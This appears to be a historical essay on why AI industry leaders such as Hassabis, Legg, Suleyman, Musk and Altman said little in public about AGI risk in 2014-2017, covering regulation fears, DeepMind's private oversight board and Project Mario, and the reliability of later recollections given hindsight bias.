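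Industry leaders could have feared stricter rules on their companies' current projects without expecting a law on AGI itself. Google was testing self-driving cars, Amazon wanted to deliver parcels by drone, and Facebook relied on personal data. Officials were already deciding what to allow in all three areas. A legislator who had heard that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat might vote for stricter rules on self-driving cars, so talk of AGI could cost a company money even if nobody built AGI for a century.

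The best evidence for this explanation would be a private message in which a leader advised colleagues to avoid the subject because of regulators. No known message about AGI risk is as direct as Fei-Fei Li's email on Project Maven. The public record is much fuller, especially for 2016, when a university panel, the White House and five large companies all addressed AI policy within a few months.

### The Stanford report

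Horvitz funded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project to examine AI's effects on society every five years for a century. Seventeen experts wrote its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Most were academics, but the panel also included Etzioni, Brooks, a Microsoft researcher and the head of X, Google's former laboratory for ambitious projects.

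The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This claim was modest because the report looked ahead only to 2030. Elsewhere the panel went further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

The panel agreed that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one use to another. They preferred separate rules for each industry, and they wanted governments to hire more people who understood AI. They thought that American and German privacy law, which combined broad goals with tough transparency requirements, had worked better than the detailed rules in France and Spain. They also reported that Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied against being designated critical to the economy, because the companies thought this could lead to regulation.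 The panel would probably have left that out if they had wanted to protect the companies.

Two passages in the report connect public fear with bad policy. In the first, the panel warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting mistakes would slow its development or drive it underground, and would hinder work on making it safe. In the second, the panel wrote that "scare-mongering" could turn people against useful technologies, and that regulation that stifled innovation would be "similarly counterproductive". This is close to the argument that talk of catastrophe leads to bad rules. But the panel was criticising other people for raising false alarms, and nothing in the report suggests that its members were hiding fears of their own.

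Peter Stone, the computer scientist who chaired the panel, made a remark that is easier to read as reticence. When John Markoff of the *New York Times* asked about the possibility of machines that surpass and threaten people, Stone replied, "It was a conscious decision not to give credence to this in the report." The panel therefore left the subject out deliberately, but people usually refuse to give credence to an idea because they think it is wrong. In Markoff's article, *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (1 September 2016), Stone did not connect the decision with regulators, and said of regulation only that there was "a right way and a wrong way" to do it.

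### The White House consultation

In May 2016 the White House announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and in June it asked the public for written comments. It received 161 responses (White House, 2016). Officials did not need the industry to tell them about catastrophe, since members of the public could raise it themselves. One early respondent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*.

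The request warned respondents that the government might publish their answers, so the answers show only what organisations were willing to say publicly. The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Is Here* quotes Facebook's James Hairston asking for a "light-touch regulatory approach" that focused on consumers and outcomes rather than the underlying technology. He wanted officials to consult industry regularly and to consider privacy and security. This was ordinary lobbying about consumer products, and he did not link it to AGI.

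The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian charity that studies how to keep superhuman machines safe, collected excerpts from other responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). It picked passages about safety and the long term, so the excerpts are a poor guide to how much each organisation cared about regulation.

| Respondent | On long-term risk | On what government should do |
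|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Ian Goodfellow) | Over the very long term, AI systems must share their users' values | Fund research early instead of reacting to serious problems |
| X (Alex Kozak) | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists the right technical challenges | No request in the excerpt |
| Boeing (Manuel Beltran) | AGI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" | Leave narrow AI unimpeded, but discuss the ethics of AGI over the long term |
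| US Chamber of Commerce (Tim Day) | Fears of "rogue AI" wrongly assume that machines can become sentient | Examine how people might use AI harmfully |
| AAAI (Stephen Smith) | Most researchers doubt the prospect of superintelligence | Consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions, but don't curtail research over "false perceptions of threat" |
| Niskanen Center (Ryan Hagemann) | "Fanciful doomsday scenarios" belong in fiction and debate clubs | Avoid discussing AI "in alarming terms" |

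The AAAI and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, come closest to connecting talk of catastrophe with bad policy. Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, told FedScoop that the government should dispel theories about a robot apocalypse. These organisations said openly that alarm could do political damage, but none of them ran a leading AI laboratory, and they were trying to discredit the alarm, not keeping quiet about a danger they believed in. The AAAI also suggested that some settings might need limits so that people could oversee the machines, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to avoid regulation altogether.

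Boeing's answer is the most surprising because federal agencies closely regulate its aircraft and buy many of them, yet its representative warned the White House about AGI in stronger language than OpenAI's did. Boeing had no AGI project to protect, so it had less to lose than Google by raising the subject. OpenAI did have one, but Goodfellow still told the government that the problem of giving machines the right values deserved public money.

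In October, the White House published its conclusion that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near- and medium-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. Officials recommended dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding some research on more distant ones. They knew that "some influential industry leaders" had warned about the danger, and President Obama told *Wired* that he and his colleagues had spoken to people like Musk. So the government had heard a blunt warning about AGI from one of the most famous people in technology, and it proposed no rules for AGI.

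Nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 2014. The officials also based part of their reasoning on the industry's views, citing a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. A company that privately expected it sooner would have had a reason not to disturb that consensus, but there is no evidence that any company kept silent for this reason.

### The Partnership on AI

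On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on AI. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) says one of the partnership's aims was to "advance public understanding" of the technology. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists Suleyman and Horvitz as its first co-chairs.

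Markoff had reported the plan four weeks earlier, after speaking to four people who were involved but not authorised to discuss it. *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* says that one of the industry's main worries was that regulators might write rules for its AI work, so the companies were trying to set up a way to police themselves. This is better evidence of a motive than a press release, because some of Markoff's sources had taken part in the negotiations, but he doesn't attribute the worry to any of them by name. The regulation the companies feared was about the "more tangible issues" they were discussing, such as jobs, transport and warfare, which Markoff contrasts with the existential threat of science fiction.

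The *New York Times* was more tentative on the day of the launch. It reported that the group would try to calm public fears and "perhaps ease corporate anxiety" about government regulation, as quoted in the blog post *High tech partnership to ease public anxiety about computers and robots* (2016). MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* described the second motive as Markoff's inference. ETCentric's summary of the story, *Tech Behemoths Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, dropped the word "perhaps" and presented the motive as one of the organisation's purposes, which later readers could easily take as established fact.

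The companies had other reasons to cooperate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* mentioned a Tesla crash in May, the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and public fear of losing jobs to robots. On the Partnership on AI's website, Horvitz listed the partnership's topics as ethics, privacy, transparency, bias, inclusiveness and safety. The American Spectator reported that he had told *The Hill* that some anxiety about AI was misplaced and could "lead to poor decisions". He may have been thinking of lawmakers, though he didn't say so. He was also sceptical in his private emails at Microsoft.

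### Altman's call for regulation

Musk and Altman both asked for regulation, which counts against the view that fear of it kept most worried leaders quiet. Musk did so in his remarks at MIT in October 2014. Altman followed with a much more detailed proposal, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates to the first week of March 2015.

Altman wrote two blog posts. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he argued that a superhuman machine could wipe people out without hating them, much as people wash off bacteria that get in the way. He criticised those who agreed that such a machine would be very dangerous but dismissed it as impossible or far off, calling this "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

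Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, wrote that every government should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He generally thought technology was over-regulated, but he made an exception where humanity's survival was in question. He proposed that governments should:

- Watch for groups developing such a machine, and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked.
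- Require safeguards beyond a certain stage, such as computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside reviews of some of the code.
- Require that the first superhuman machine do no harm to humanity, detect any others under development, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
- Give plenty of research money to groups that complied, especially those working on safety.

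Altman admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the third proposal. He also answered the objection that regulation would let another country get there first. He thought American companies had such a large lead that they were unlikely to lose it because of a little regulation. He thought the government had "broken all trust with the tech community" and so didn't expect the industry to welcome the existing authorities, which is why he wanted a new agency.

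In the same post he gave three reasons why people had said so little about how to reduce the threat. Many were almost proud of believing that no machine could match the human brain, others found the problem very hard, and superhuman machines were probably decades away while the world already had urgent problems. He didn't mention fear of regulation. That may have been tact, since he wanted the industry's support. He was also explaining why there were so few proposals, not why particular executives were silent.

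Brockman and Sutskever gave a similar explanation in private. In an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they criticised AI experts who didn't regard safety as an issue "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". They made the remark in passing during an argument about who would control OpenAI, and they had no reason to protect the industry's reputation. So people who worried about AGI and knew the field well blamed disbelief both publicly and privately, though they could have been wrong about their colleagues.

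Altman's private words also matched his public ones. When he proposed a laboratory to Musk on 25 May 2015, he wrote that they would "obviously" comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. His support may have been self-interested, since his fourth proposal would have sent government money to a laboratory like the one he was about to start. Even so, he evidently thought that regulation could help him, and other founders could have thought the same.

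### The regulation letter

Altman's email to Musk of 24 June 2015 shows that they were planning a letter on regulation, which would be more public than a blog post. After setting out the new laboratory's mission and governance, Altman said he thought they should wait to release "the regulation letter" until the laboratory was under way. He could then release it with a message saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and he suspected that "after it's out more people will be willing to get behind it". Musk replied, "Agree on all." Field also reads this as a plan for a letter calling for AI regulation.

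The last remark is the closest thing in the exhibits to evidence that other people were holding back. Altman evidently believed that some of them would support regulation only after somebody else had. But he didn't name them or give their reasons, and fear of regulation is a poor explanation for the behaviour he predicted. People who oppose rules have little reason to endorse them just because a letter demanding them has appeared, unless the rules begin to look inevitable. Fear of looking foolish would explain the behaviour better, because it gives people a very good reason to wait until others have spoken.

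The offer to leave Musk off the letter is harder to interpret. It can't have been meant to hide his opinion, which was already public. Altman may have wanted readers to focus on the proposal instead of Musk, or he may have known that Musk was unsure about admitting his role in the laboratory. The delay is easier to explain, because Altman was timing the letter around the launch of a new organisation. That was a publicity decision, not a sign that he feared regulation.

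According to the first complaint Musk filed against OpenAI, in a California state court in February 2024, Hassabis contacted him in April 2015 after hearing from several people that Musk was drafting a letter to the president in favour of regulating AI. Musk defended the idea, arguing that good regulation might speed AI up in the long run, because without it a serious accident could lead to a ban. His contacting Musk shows that Hassabis was paying attention to the prospect of regulation, but not that he opposed it, and the complaint gives only Musk's account.

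The letter seems never to have appeared. According to the complaint, it came out in October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including Hawking's, but this description fits the Future of Life Institute's open letter. That letter didn't ask for regulation, and it had been public since January, so it can't be the one that Altman was still holding back in June. Altman had been waiting for OpenAI to launch, but its launch announcement in December didn't mention regulation either. He and Musk may have dropped the idea because they couldn't find enough signatories or because they were busy hiring, but the published emails don't establish the reason.

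### Rules for products and rules for AGI

Technology companies did fear regulation in these years, and they were open about it. An Amazon executive complained to a Senate committee in March 2015 that the Federal Aviation Administration was too slow to approve drones. That December, Google said it was "gravely disappointed" with draft California rules that would have required a licensed driver in every self-driving car. Both companies named the rule or agency they objected to and explained why.

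There was nothing similar to fight over with AGI, since no agency was responsible for it and no legislature was close to restricting it. The most detailed proposal was a blog post by an investor, who admitted it wasn't specific enough. Companies rarely shape their public statements around a law nobody has drafted, so the fear probably mattered most where AGI might affect rules for products they already sold. It would have been strongest among policy staff in 2016, when the White House was asking for advice. Fear of regulation is a weak explanation for what DeepMind's founders wrote for Edge more than a year earlier.

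This view also fits few of the leaders. Ng and LeCun doubted the danger, and Musk and Altman asked for regulation. Schmidt, who dealt with governments more than most of the others, had good reason to worry about new rules, but no private statement shows that he believed in the danger he dismissed. Hassabis is the most plausible candidate, because he took the risk seriously, worked for a company with a lot to lose and had heard about the letter, but he did not mention regulators in his January 2016 email to Musk.

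## The view that they preferred to act in private

On this view, leaders like Hassabis took the danger of AGI seriously but thought contracts, boards and closed meetings would do more good than public warnings. Contracts would bind the few people who might build AGI. A public warning from the head of a laboratory would reach everyone, including journalists who wanted a story about killer robots and competitors who would mostly take it as a sign that AGI was possible. By January 2016, when Hassabis warned Musk that OpenAI's approach might be dangerous, Hassabis had spent more than two years trying to bring AGI under control by contract.

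DeepMind is the best test of this view because its founders left more evidence of acting privately than anyone else in the industry. One of them had also spoken very openly about the danger of AGI before the founders had much to lose.

### Legg's early statements

On 31 October 2009, about a year before DeepMind was officially founded, Legg gave a lecture, "Machine Super Intelligence", to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Two days later, Wood (2009) described the last of the lecture's 43 slides in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*.

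Legg called that slide the "Halloween Scenario". He assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would do a million billion calculations a second, researchers would know how to build powerful learning networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. But nobody would have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", a way to design machines that stay safe for people however intelligent they become. Wood feared that superintelligence might appear suddenly when somebody moved an almost human-level program onto one of the big machines. He saw no easy way to shift researchers towards safety, because they worked independently in many countries.

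In written answers to LessWrong in June 2011, Legg estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so pretty efficiently.

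That December he wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged. The Edge essay he signed three years later described a generation of research still to come. Unless he had changed his mind, the essay gave readers a later date than he had given smaller audiences.

One of Legg's 2011 answers comes close to giving a reason for keeping quiet. He thought people were too little aware of the risk, but he called awareness a "double edged sword". He wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be starting to panic in secret, which could lead to an arms race. He also doubted that anyone could do much reliable safety work before understanding how an AGI would function. Someone who believed all this might well choose to build AGI carefully inside a company and avoid alarming governments.

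But Legg didn't recommend secrecy, and he gave these answers on a public website. He became harder to interview after Google bought DeepMind. In early 2014 someone on LessWrong asked him for a follow-up about whether his opinion of the risk had changed. Legg replied that DeepMind wasn't doing any media at the time. That could have been Google's rule, the founders' choice, or normal behaviour for a newly acquired company.

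### The conditions of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, the founders had asked Google not to use their technology for military or intelligence purposes and to set up a board on ethics and safety. The companies didn't mention the board when they announced the sale. The Information's *News Bulletin* reported the board's existence the same day, and The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* says the public learned of it only through this leak.

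Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, that the two companies had signed a contract giving the board control of the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI. Senior London barristers had drawn up the contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was not just a cosmetic concession. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. Most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, and the contract seems never to have become public, so outsiders can't check how strong it was.

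The board apparently mattered to the founders when they chose a buyer. Tallinn, the early investor, told the Guardian that Google's offer wasn't the best one financially and that DeepMind took it partly because of the promised board, though he admitted he hadn't seen the details of the negotiations. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of a recent biography of Hassabis, confirms that Facebook offered more money, but says Hassabis mainly wanted Google's computing power and turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both accounts could be true, since Hassabis could have wanted the computing power and the board. Even if the board came second, the founders used some of their bargaining power to get it, which people don't usually do for a precaution they consider pointless.

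The board's existence was public. *MIT Technology Review* profiled Hassabis late in 2014, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported, based on the profile, that he wanted the board to consider AI's dangers. But neither DeepMind nor Google would say who the members were or what they discussed. Google was able to run a panel openly, as it did in 2014 when it named a group of experts to advise it on the European "right to be forgotten", held the meetings in public, and had Schmidt help lead them.

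People outside the company soon began to speculate about the board. In February 2014, Lin and Selinger wondered in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* whether Google was building a robot army or something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. They also asked what DeepMind was worried about, and whether the board was an ordinary precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. If the founders kept the board quiet to avoid such talk, it didn't work, because a secret board to control a dangerous technology attracts more speculation than a published list of professors.

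### Suleyman's talk in London

In June 2015 Suleyman spoke at a Bloomberg conference on AI in London, where he called existential fears about the technology "preposterous". Business Insider's *Google*, a short report of the talk, quotes him complaining that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He described AI as a tool that people control and limit, like a washing machine or a tractor. He spent several minutes on slides about natural disasters, which he considered more urgent. When somebody asked about the oversight board, he said DeepMind would make it public in due course.

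Suleyman was speaking for a company whose contract with Google dealt with control of AGI, and one of his co-founders had called AI the century's greatest risk. He may still have been giving his own opinion rather than covering for them. His view hadn't changed by 2023, the year Hassabis and Legg signed a statement about extinction. According to a headline from that year on Fortune's *DeepMind* page, he called AI's existential threat a "completely bonkers" distraction. He had left Google by then, though he was running an AI company of his own.

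He could hold this opinion and still want a strong board, because a board with power over a company's technology would be useful against surveillance, weapons or mass unemployment even if AI never threatened to take over. According to *Book review*, he was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for such a board, and he consistently worried about several medium to large risks.

Suleyman's remarks in London still affected how people saw DeepMind. Turner and Bergen (2019), in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, call him a key public face of the company. Officials and journalists often heard DeepMind's view of AI's dangers from the founder who apparently worried least about extinction. No known document shows that Hassabis and Legg planned this, but if they disagreed with him, they don't seem to have said so in public.

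### The meeting at SpaceX

On 14 August 2015, two months after Suleyman's talk, Musk hosted a meeting of the oversight board in a conference room at SpaceX's headquarters near Los Angeles. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), lists Page, Brin and Schmidt among those present. Hoffman also attended, as did Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival.

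DeepMind's founders told the others that they were pushing ahead with their work but knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause an explosion of disinformation, and that the public would blame Google as machines took their jobs. He thought Google would have to share its wealth and help provide a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

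This is further evidence that Suleyman meant what he said in London. In private, in front of people who took extinction seriously, he chose to talk about jobs and disinformation. But he was much more alarming about them than he had been in public. In London he had told his audience that DeepMind was building AI to empower humanity, while at SpaceX he told Google's leaders that angry crowds might come for them. So he may have held back in public about unemployment rather than extinction.

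The board never held a second meeting, according to Metz and colleagues. Isaacson, who calls the body a "safety council", also writes in Time that the SpaceX meeting was its only one, and says Musk decided that the whole thing was worthless. Google's leaders had little reason to attend another meeting after hearing a request for money to offset harms that two of them didn't believe in.

Musk was also a poor choice of overseer. When he learned at the end of 2013 that Google wanted to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise the money to stop the sale. He talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour from an upstairs closet at a party, and told him that Page should not control the future of AI. Musk was still bitter in 2015. Brockman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk had been "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. According to AIChief, Brockman also recalled a dinner with Musk and Altman at which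 the first question he remembered from Musk was whether Hassabis was evil.

Four months after the SpaceX meeting, Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. According to *Book review*, Hassabis felt that they had claimed to act in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to double-cross him. The emails in *Musk v. Altman* support only part of this. Musk and Altman had already agreed on an outline for the laboratory in June, so the idea didn't come from the SpaceX meeting. But Musk did attend a confidential briefing on DeepMind's plans seven weeks after agreeing to help start a rival. The dates also count against Isaacson, who writes as if Musk began looking for ways to counter Google because the meeting had disappointed him.

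This was a serious setback for anyone who hoped to deal with AGI risk privately. Private oversight works only if the people involved trust each other, since nobody outside the group can check what they do. DeepMind had invited the wealthy people who worried most about AGI, and at least one of them was already planning to compete with DeepMind.

### Hassabis's answer in January 2016

Five months after the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind held a press conference to announce that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. The Guardian asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He said the board discussed confidential matters because it was internal, and its main purpose for the moment was to teach its members about the issues. He added that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet,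 but DeepMind might say more in future.

If the board met only once, the claim that it was progressing very well is hard to explain. One possible explanation is that several bodies went by the same name. The outsiders who came to SpaceX may have stopped meeting while a smaller internal panel, on which Hodson's source placed the founders, continued to exist under the contract. A year later, a DeepMind spokesperson told the Guardian that bringing in independent experts took a big investment of time, as though the company were still putting a board together. In either case, Hassabis gave the public the impression that oversight was working after the board's best-known outside member had given up on it.

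Suleyman gave another reason for the lack of news. According to Nature World News (2016), he said the board would concentrate on full general-purpose learning systems, and that DeepMind was decades away from the risks the board was meant to address. He was also building a team of academics, lawyers and economists to study the issues, but only three or four people were working on it. When someone asked what gave Google the right to choose the board without oversight, he said he had asked Page the same thing. The answer was surprisingly candid for a Google employee, and it suggests that DeepMind's founders were unhappy with the arrangement.

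### Project Mario

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), the biography of Hassabis that *Book review* discusses, describes secret negotiations between DeepMind's founders and Google that began in 2015 under the code name Project Mario. That August, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, with some of its businesses as separate subsidiaries. The founders wanted DeepMind to have more independence than an ordinary subsidiary.

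They proposed a board of nine to govern DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent ones. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either would have needed at least two of the independent members for a majority. The independent members would therefore have settled the most important disputes about AGI, although much would have depended on who appointed them.

In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, which sets out a deal's main terms before the final contract. Google never granted the independence that DeepMind's founders wanted. The founders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Mallaby reports that Hoffman offered $1 billion of it, as much as OpenAI's backers had announced in total. His offer is a little surprising, given how angry Hassabis had been with him over OpenAI.

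Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, after Alphabet had paid it £54 million for its services. At that rate, the $5 billion would have covered more than ten years of losses, even without Alphabet's payments. But DeepMind's costs were growing quickly, and it would have had to find computing power elsewhere. Above all, Google owned the company, so the founders couldn't take it away without Google's consent, however much they raised. They could only resign and hope their researchers would follow.

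Google did not consent. DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, according to Metz and colleagues, but they and their staff stayed after Google responded by raising their pay and share awards. *Book review* describes tension that year between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, who seemed short-sighted about what AI could do. The reviewer thought Google's founders understood AI's potential better but weren't involved enough in the company by then to offset Pichai's influence.

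The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. Suleyman had gone on leave in 2019 after controversy over some of his projects. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group under Hassabis. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he is giving up that job to become chairman.

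### What private action achieved

Closed meetings helped experts discuss AGI risk without causing a panic. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a private meeting at Asilomar in California. According to the New York Times (2018), Hassabis, LeCun, Etzioni, Bostrom and Musk attended, though they disagreed strongly about the danger. The Institute then published a list of principles, which Hassabis and others signed. One principle called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The open letter of 2015, which followed the first such conference, had mentioned only "pitfalls". Two years of private discussion may have led people to accept plainer language that they would have avoided before.

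Bostrom, whose book had done much to publicise the danger, defended DeepMind for saying little. He told the Guardian in 2017 that the board dealt with long-term issues, so doing the work well mattered more than doing it quickly. He couldn't think of another case in which a large company had bought a small group and set up a mechanism to make sure it used the group's inventions ethically and safely. His institute at Oxford had ties to the people involved, and Ord, who attended the SpaceX meeting, worked there, but Bostrom had little to gain from trusting a board that did nothing.

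Hassabis also had some influence at Google that he might have lost by attacking the company in public. Hodson found that DeepMind's researchers were often more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. DeepMind's triumphs also gave Google good publicity when it needed it, and Page sympathised with Hassabis. With these advantages, Hassabis could reasonably expect to achieve more by talking to Page privately than by giving an interview about extinction. Musk had spoken publicly about the risk since 2014, and although this had brought him enormous attention, it had not led to any rules for AGI by the end of 2016.

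DeepMind's private approach left its founders with no one to turn to when Google refused. Hardly anyone outside knew what Google had promised, so nobody could object when the board stopped meeting. Legislators and journalists didn't know about the term sheet, so they couldn't ask why it had come to nothing. Even DeepMind's employees learned of the plan to separate only in 2017, at a company retreat in Scotland, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. By contrast, Google gave up Project Maven within about three months of its employees learning of it. The founders never campaigned openly for DeepMind's independence, and such a campaign might have failed too, since Maven was a small contract and DeepMind was one of Google's most valuable possessions.

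The panel that oversaw DeepMind's health projects gives some idea of what openness could have done. DeepMind named its members, who included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and they were free to criticise the company publicly. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more for show than for oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when he asked for powers like those of a company director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, considered its freedom to speak more radical than Bracken had expected.

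In November 2018 Google took over the health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, and the panel couldn't prevent the move. Publicity evidently did not make up for a lack of legal power, but it let outsiders see when a promise was in doubt. Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patients' data to Google accounts or products. People quoted this back at the company when Google took over, but nobody could do the same with the promises about AGI.

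### Protecting a lead and gaining independence

Companies usually conceal their plans from competitors, so DeepMind had a reason for secrecy apart from any fear of AGI. Hassabis's commercial motive is hard to separate from his concern about safety. According to passages in *Book review*, he thought the safest way to create superintelligence was in a "singleton" scenario, in which one project builds it without rivals. He imagined a group of elite scientists working on it in a secluded place, like the Manhattan Project.

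If Hassabis believed this, keeping DeepMind ahead was his safety plan. A public warning could have encouraged competitors and led to the arms race that Legg had feared in 2011. When people who had heard DeepMind's plans founded OpenAI, it must have seemed to confirm that talking to outsiders was a mistake. But the same belief would be convenient for anyone who simply wanted to win, and Hassabis's competitors had no way to tell whether he was motivated by safety or by winning.

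DeepMind's publicity doesn't fit this explanation well. The company published its best results in leading journals, and according to Hodson, 280 million people watched AlphaGo's match in Seoul. A laboratory that wanted to avoid a race would probably not have advertised its progress on that scale. DeepMind was reserved mainly about AGI itself. Hodson reports that some researchers struggled through layers of approval before they could submit work for publication, and that the company believed it had to be careful "to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI". This is the most direct description of DeepMind's reticence by anyone with access to its staff, but it dates from 2019 and fits a fear of bad publicity just as well as a preference for acting in private.

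The founders may also have wanted independence for its own sake. Hodson writes that Hassabis was reluctant to give up the company he had built, had always insisted on staying in London, and tried to protect its autonomy from the start. A safety board that could keep DeepMind's most valuable technology from Google would have served him well even if AGI turned out to be harmless. Google's executives could reasonably have suspected that they were being asked to pay for a laboratory that its founders would still control.

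The proposed board of nine is some evidence against the most cynical version of this view. With only three seats, the founders could have lost any vote, including one against their own research. If they had cared only about their freedom, they would have asked for a majority or for no outsiders at all. The evidence would be stronger if the proposal had set out who would choose the independent members, and what those members could do if DeepMind and Alphabet, with six votes between them, both wanted to release something dangerous.

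## How much weight later memoirs, interviews and court documents can bear

Much of what outsiders know about DeepMind's private efforts, and about what most AI leaders believed in 2015, comes from memoirs, interviews and testimony produced years later, many of them after 2022. Even an honest person can get such an account badly wrong, because people remember their own past opinions less well than they suppose.

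### How people misremember what they believed

In February 1972 President Richard Nixon was about to visit Beijing, and in May he went to Moscow. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used the two trips to test how well people remember their own forecasts. (They published the study in a journal in 1975, and psychologists usually cite it by that date.)

Fischhoff and Beyth gave students at two Israeli universities a list of fifteen things that might happen on a trip by Nixon, and asked how likely each was, from 0 to 100%. The list included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The students didn't know there would be a second stage. Two weeks later for some, and three to six months later for others, they were asked to recall the probabilities they had given. Anyone who had forgotten a number had to give the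 one they would have given before the trip. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

Just under 120 students completed both stages. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The error was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with only 57% tending to remember a lower number than they had given. The error for events they believed had happened seemed to grow with time, from 67% of students after two weeks to 84% after three to six months, although this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

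The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. They thought that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred, but that hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people trying to recall an old forecast start from what they believe now and adjust too little towards what they knew then.

Hindsight bias can distort later recollections. According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), a research unit of the CIA, people who learn an outcome revise their view of the situation without noticing, and afterwards can't recover their earlier view. Experimenters warned one group about the bias and told them to compensate for it, but they couldn't. The students in these experiments had nothing to gain from having been right. The Center expected a larger bias in professionals whose careers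 and self-esteem depend on their past judgement. Founders of AI laboratories fit that description.

Hindsight bias is usually modest, however, so a leader's memory of 2015 may well be right. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39, which psychologists consider small to medium. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat a different experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975, of which one succeeded and two failed.

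The students knew how Nixon's trips had turned out, whereas nobody knows yet whether AGI will cause a catastrophe. But the leaders have learned since 2015 that AI improved much faster than most of them expected, and that may be enough to change their memories. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), in which people learned the true values of some objects and then misremembered their earlier estimates for other objects of the same sort. Someone who has watched chatbots pass professional exams may similarly remember AGI as having seemed closer and more worrying in 2015 than it did.

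Hindsight bias makes people remember their views as more consistent than they were. People who are alarmed now tend to remember being alarmed early, and those who still dismiss the danger may forget a moment of doubt. An account of a change of mind, such as Bengio's admission that he had looked away from the arguments, deserves more trust because it goes against this bias.

### The credit for having worried early

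In 2015 a researcher who admitted to fearing AGI risked ridicule. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following May hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. After that, people who had worried early looked far-sighted. Having worried early could help them sell a book or get a hearing from lawmakers, and it reassured people who wondered whether the builders of a dangerous technology had thought about the danger.

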